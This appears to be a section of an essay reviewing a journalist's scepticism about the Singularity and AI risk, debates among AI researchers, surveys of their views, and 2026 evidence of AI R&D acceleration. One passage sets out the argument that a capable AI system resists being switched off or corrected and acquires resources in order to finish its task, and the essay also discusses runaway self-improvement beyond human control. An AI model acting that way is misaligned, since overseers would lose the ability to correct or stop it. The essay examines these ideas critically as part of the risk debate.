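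At least one early researcher had an inkling of this. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that translating languages and recognising patterns might take a new kind of computer, in which no single part had an easily described job and only groups of parts performed a function. A trained network fits this description well, though Shannon thought such a machine might be very difficult for people to invent.

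### Specialised systems

Sofge takes his argument about specialised systems from the novelist Ramez Naam, who told him that "we're not actually trending towards general AI" but only building better specialised systems. Naam said that fifty years earlier, people would have expected the first computer to beat a human at chess to be a sentient machine that could also write poetry and tell right from wrong. Deep Blue was nothing like that. Naam was right about what people had expected. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history which says the first AI researchers believed the essence of great chess would also be the core of human intellectual behaviour.

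Naam's remark was a fair description of AI in 2014, when IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could not play chess or drive a car. It held up for less than ten years as a claim about the trend. By late 2026 a single model, with a single set of parameters, could write poetry, discuss right and wrong, translate, write software and prove theorems.

Sofge considered one way specialised systems might become general, which was for someone to join them together, but he doubted it would work. Today's models instead became general through training on a single specialised task, predicting text. That task is as narrow as playing chess, which teaches a computer only chess, but people write about everything, so a network that predicts text well has to pick up grammar, chemistry, law and arithmetic.

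The models are still not AGI in the full sense. Simon's 1960 list of the work people would keep, which included rough manual jobs and face-to-face service, has proved much more accurate than the prediction he made alongside it.

### Computing power

Sofge says the Singularity's proponents think that intelligence "can be brute-forced into existence, through sheer processing power", and that Simon and Minsky thought the same. But Simon and Minsky thought nearly the opposite. Simon and Newell's address was about heuristics, rules of thumb that let a program find a good answer without searching through every possibility. In 1961 Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A Samsung smartphone of 2015 was 2.9 million times faster than that computer. Both men badly underestimated how much computation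 intelligence would require, so their failed forecasts are, if anything, evidence that computing power matters.

Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, made a more careful version of the argument when Sofge interviewed him for Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Selman said that people confuse what a machine could do in principle with what it can do in practice, and wrongly assume that more resources will make capability rise explosively. Many problems grow exponentially, so even enormous resources run out quickly. If a program searching for a proof has ten possible moves at every step, there are 10<sup>*n*</sup> sequences of *n* moves. A computer that can check a million sequences can check every six-step proof, but one a million times faster can check only up to twelve steps.

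This is sound, but it assumes that the program searches blindly. If a trained network can reject eight of the ten moves at each step, the original computer reaches almost twenty steps and the faster one almost forty. Developers of modern AI use much of their computing power to train networks that make such guesses. Sofge was right that processing power is not enough by itself, since developers also needed data and good training methods. But those who had them could keep improving performance by adding computing power, which is most of what he denied. They also found new ways to use that power. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

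Selman also doubted that computers would become great programmers or great mathematicians. He thought the computational barriers to both "may actually be fundamental barriers". On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me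 near the finish line".

That disposes of the fundamental barrier, at least in mathematics, though Selman had said only that there might be one. Armstrong and Sotala had picked this very problem in 2012 as an example of an insight whose date nobody could predict. The proof also more or less fulfils the theorem prediction that Sofge left out of Simon's list, 59 years late. (Simon wanted the computer to discover the theorem too, and Bernhard Riemann got there first.)

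### The runaway

Vinge expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". The best public evidence on whether one has begun comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

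Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmark results have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5–2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

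Selman may still be right that adding resources won't cause an intelligence explosion. METR measured something closer to Good's mechanism, in which machines help to design better machines. In 2014 Sofge could fairly say that believers lacked evidence of this, but they now have some.

A single doubling of pace is still weak evidence for a runaway, because Good's argument depends on whether each improvement leads to another at least as large. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of the rest concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's estimate also implies only about two years of progress in one, whereas Vinge thought the human era might end within a month or two of the machines' awakening, or even a day or two.

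Some executives say the Singularity is already here. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and in October Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. They must be using the word more loosely than Vinge did, because neither half of his definition has been met yet. People were still directing the research at Anthropic when METR interviewed them, and METR felt able to forecast a year ahead.

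Even some of the most alarmed readers of METR's report place runaway self-improvement in the future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving AI by themselves. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or that some bottleneck could intervene. Kurzweil's date of 2029 and the end of Vinge's range, 2030, have not passed, so Sofge cannot yet count either as a missed deadline.

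## The appeal to AI researchers and Scott Alexander's reply

In 2014 Sofge argued mainly from the history of the Singularity, and the critic of it he relied on most was the novelist Ramez Naam. In early 2015 he began to appeal to the authority of people who build AI. He wrote that few of them feared superintelligence, and that the famous men who did (Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates) were not AI researchers.

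This fits badly with the earlier essay, which used Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky to show that AI experts cannot forecast their own field. Sofge could have answered that AI researchers usually promise too much, so people should believe them when they promise little. That answer was reasonable in 2015, but not after language models began to improve faster than most experts expected.

### The open letter

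About 70 researchers gathered in Puerto Rico on 2 January 2015 for three days of talks on AI safety. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, invited no reporters. Days later it released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which calls for more research on making AI systems do what people want and does not mention superintelligence.

Sofge responded in Popular Science the same week. He complained that news outlets were treating the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines, and that CNET and BBC News had not quoted anyone who worked on it. Reporters instead quoted old remarks by Musk and Hawking. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, a Slashdot post promoting the article, malachiorion (2015) wrote that reporters were getting the story wrong "on purpose". He made a good case that the coverage was lazy,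 but gave no evidence that it was dishonest.

Bart Selman, who had contributed to the letter, told Sofge it was meant to calm the hysteria and raise more immediate concerns. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us", and thought "a few people" should work on defining the problem, much as physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic cataclysm. He worried that a system with a high-level goal might achieve it in a way nobody had anticipated, which is much the same worry AI-risk writers have about far more capable systems. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing except superintelligence.

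Sofge concluded that the institute hoped researchers would explore runaway AI, but without any particular urgency. That same week, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In an update, Sofge admitted that he had "underplayed" the institute's interest in immediate action on superintelligence, or perhaps underestimated Musk's panic. He also complained that journalists now had another alarming quotation from someone who wasn't an AI researcher. But Musk was deferring to AI researchers too. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and that he agreed with them.

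The letter came with a longer research agenda, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, drafted by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015). In the 23 January version, about three of the eight pages of text concern AI that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argue that the chance of such AI need only be non-negligible to justify a modest investment in safety, as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also cite a 2008–09 panel, co-chaired by Selman, whose members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen but still wanted more research. Selman told Sofge much the same thing in 2015. Sofge knew the agenda had a section on superintelligence but treated it as a courtesy to an "extreme minority" of researchers.

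### Four researchers against Bill Gates

On 28 January, while answering questions on Reddit, Gates said he too was worried about AI. He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern "a few decades after that", according to a BBC report quoted in *Bill Gates on the dangers of A.I*. Sofge replied in Popular Science with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) and asked for "any indication that artificial superintelligence is a tangible threat".

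Sofge questioned Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, who had founded the AI start-up Vicarious; Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook; and Yoshua Bengio, who ran a machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal. He had first contacted them for a print story, and said he picked them for their experience in machine learning and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), not for opinions they had already published. LeCun and Bengio were excellent choices, since today's leading models grew out of deep learning.

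The researchers' answers were mostly about the present. One said they would be baffled if they could build a machine as intelligent as a mouse in the near future. LeCun distinguished intelligence from autonomy, and called Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". Bengio, by Sofge's own account, left open what might happen in the future. None of this contradicts Gates, who was talking about a time decades away.

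Sofge nevertheless concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" are "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future". Earlier that month he had acknowledged that a few AI researchers were "extremely concerned", but his conclusion left them out. They included Stuart Russell, whose textbook many of the unworried researchers had presumably taught from.

Four interviews could not support such a sweeping claim. If a fifth of all AI researchers had been worried, there would still have been a chance of about 41% (0.8<sup>4</sup>) that four picked at random were all unworried. Two of these four also ran the same company, so the sample was not independent.

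All four also signed the open letter. George and Phoenix had signed by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). LeCun and Bengio had signed by 12 May, when Korbonits (2015) noted their names in a blog post, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence*. Someone could sign the letter without fearing superintelligence. But Sofge had written of Vicarious that superintelligence was "simply not on their radar", which is hard to believe of George, whose feedback the research agenda acknowledges.

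The print story appeared in the March issue and is online as Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*. Sofge almost certainly wrote it, since it quotes George, LeCun and Bengio, three of the people he had contacted for a print story. The story is a little more careful, saying that "few" people in AI are particularly worried. Bengio says that "what people in my field do worry about is the fear-mongering", partly because "crazy people" who believe the warnings might attack researchers (*Transcendence* begins with such an attack).

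### Alexander's list

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that May in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He quoted Sofge's sentence about genuine AI researchers, along with an article about the AI researcher Andrew Ng and a new article by Naam. He was answering the Gates article, where Sofge's sentence appeared, and did not discuss *The End Is A.I.* or its argument about science fiction.

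No AI-risk writer seems to have answered the 2014 essay directly. In August 2015 Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected rebuttals to critics in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser 2015). He lists Alexander's post as a reply to "Ramez Naam and others" and doesn't name Sofge. He included only replies to work published after 3 September 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, so the list would have omitted any reply to the earlier essay.

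Alexander complained, with some justification, that journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) reports that Naam had turned to Michael Littman of Brown University and three of his peers. Littman's remark there, that dread predictions of computers waking up and turning on people are "simply not realistic", had already appeared in March in a Fortune article, *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015). Sherman's five sceptics included an economist and an ethicist.

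Alexander answered with a list of his own, limited to prestigious AI researchers who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or both. He named ten living researchers, plus Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The list included Russell and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s. It also included Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, who had warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".

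Alexander openly chose these people for their opinions, so his list cannot show how common those opinions were. The list also mixes people who feared the Singularity with people who merely expected it, such as Hans Moravec, who welcomed robots as humanity's heirs. But Sofge had claimed that genuine AI researchers were not worried, and a few eminent exceptions are enough to refute that. Sofge chose his experts in a better way than Alexander did, but he drew a much stronger conclusion than his evidence allowed.

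One of Alexander's readers objected that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, much as astrophysicists seem strangely hopeful about life on Mars. Alexander replied that critics couldn't reject AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. Another reader pointed out that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically correct, but it would also rule out Sofge's experts.

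### When to start

Alexander did not think the two lists represented opposing camps. He thought the leaders of the AI-risk movement agreed with sceptics that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He wrote that the difference was "about when we should start preparing". He described both sides as saying that a couple of bright people should work on the problem and that nobody should panic, though in opposite order.

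His best evidence came from LeCun, who had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". LeCun added that, as Bengio had written, there was "quite a bit of time". LeCun probably gave this answer to Sofge for the Gates article, since Sofge says that LeCun's answer referred to Bengio. If so, Sofge's article included a call for precautions, although he meant it to show that there was nothing to guard against.

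Eric Horvitz of Microsoft also appears on both sides. In Sherman's article he says of humans losing control, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." Alexander quotes him telling National Public Radio that the stakes were high enough to make even a small chance "worth investing time and effort to be proactive". The two statements are compatible, but a journalist could make Horvitz sound like a sceptic or a believer by quoting only one.

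Krakovna, whom Sofge had quoted in January to criticize the alarmist press, recommended Alexander's post. Krakovna (2015), *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, says in summary that researchers agree that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

Alexander made the two sides sound closer than they were. LeCun thought a disaster very unlikely, while Russell warned of problems that might end the species, so they disagreed about the danger as well as the timing. At least one AI-risk writer, Max Tegmark, also wanted more than a couple of bright people working on the problem. He had suggested spending at least 1% of GDP on it.

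Alexander did identify two real disagreements near the end of his post. One is about speed. If AI improves gradually, researchers can deal with problems as they appear, but in what he calls a "hard takeoff" events would move too fast, so the work has to come first. The other is about goals. One of Naam's experts had said that smart computers "won't create their own goals", and Alexander replied that this was exactly the problem. A machine can be dangerous while pursuing only the goal people gave it:

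1. Somebody gives a capable system a task.
2. The system cannot finish the task if people switch it off or change its goal.
3. Avoiding both therefore helps with almost any task, and so does acquiring more resources.
4. Unless its designers prevent it, the system has a reason to resist correction, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

The institute's research agenda makes much the same argument. LeCun's distinction between intelligence and autonomy doesn't fully answer it, because people may want to give a machine a task and let it work alone. Alexander doubted that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject understood the possibility of a hard takeoff. If he was right, neither he nor Sofge should have relied much on a list of researchers' names.

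### What surveys found

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, described the weakness of such lists in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017). She wrote that a good collection of quotations can show that worry about AI is "no longer a fringe view", but that readers also need to know how many names there are in total.

Alexander had cited one survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2014. On average, its respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Alexander warned that people who took the idea seriously might have been more likely to respond, although Müller and Bostrom had tried to control for this. Alexander also noted that Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected human-level AI significantly later than the respondents did.

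A survey by Grace and her colleagues, with 352 responses, put the question of priorities directly. In a later post, Slate Star Codex reported how researchers rated the value of working on the risk from badly chosen AI goals now, compared with other problems in the field:

| Value of working on it now | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much less valuable | 22% |
| Less valuable | 41% |
| As valuable | 28% |
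| More valuable | 7% |
| Much more valuable | 1.4% |

As Sofge had said, most of the researchers (63%) gave the problem a lower priority than other work, and only about 8% gave it a higher one. But Alexander also reported that many of them accepted the basic argument that AI with badly chosen goals could be dangerous, while Sofge thought the danger was imaginary.

Cognitive Revolution's *Surveying 2,700+ AI Researchers on the Industry's Future* reports that Grace's team surveyed a much larger group in 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Researchers have predicted dates poorly, which is a reason not to treat these figures as a measurement of the danger. But a journalist could no longer describe worried researchers as an extreme minority.

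### Bengio and LeCun since 2015

Bengio was still reassuring in January 2016, when he told MIT Technology Review that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress of AI. In the interview, quoted in the online discussion *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, he said that machines improved themselves only very slowly and in specialised ways. He worried more about misuse than about computers taking over, but thought people should be talking about the risks. David Krueger, a PhD student in Bengio's laboratory, compared the interview with Sofge's Gates article and called it significant progress. He said that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all shifted their views on the issue.

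Bengio moved much further in 2023, when he signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* quotes him from that April, saying that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and "my opinion on these topics has changed". He said he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he went through the arguments partly because "I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He has campaigned on the subject ever since. In *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, he told University Affairs that many people had been worried but "didn't speak up for fear of being judged". Russell had said something similar before Alexander's post, which suggests that public statements in 2015 understated how many researchers were worried.

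Bengio's change of mind matters more than another name on Alexander's list would, because he gave a reason others can check. In 2015 he thought there was plenty of time, but AI then advanced faster than he expected.

Alexander's description of the agreement is also out of date. In 2015 he could say the leaders of the AI-risk movement opposed bans on AI research. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute, whose first letter Sofge had called "pretty bloodless", called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This would not ban AI research in general, but it goes much further than having a couple of bright people work on the problem.

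LeCun has remained a sceptic. In a half-joking Facebook post, reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), he wrote that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. TechSpot reported that by October 2024 he was calling fears for human survival "complete B.S." and saying that large language models were not as smart as a house cat and would never lead to AGI. The comparison no longer holds for abstract reasoning, since such models can now prove theorems, but LeCun may still be right that AGI needs a different design. Manyika and LeCun discussed the limits of the mainstream approach, and what should replace it, in the journal *Dædalus* in 2026.

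In May 2026 LeCun also attacked warnings that AI will wipe out large numbers of office jobs. "Don't listen to CEOs," he said, according to Fortune (2026), because they have an interest in making their products sound powerful. He advised people to listen to economists instead. This is Sofge's 2015 argument applied to jobs, and it is reasonable advice about company executives. But it is no reason to dismiss Bengio's warnings, since Bengio is one of the experts Sofge told his readers to trust.
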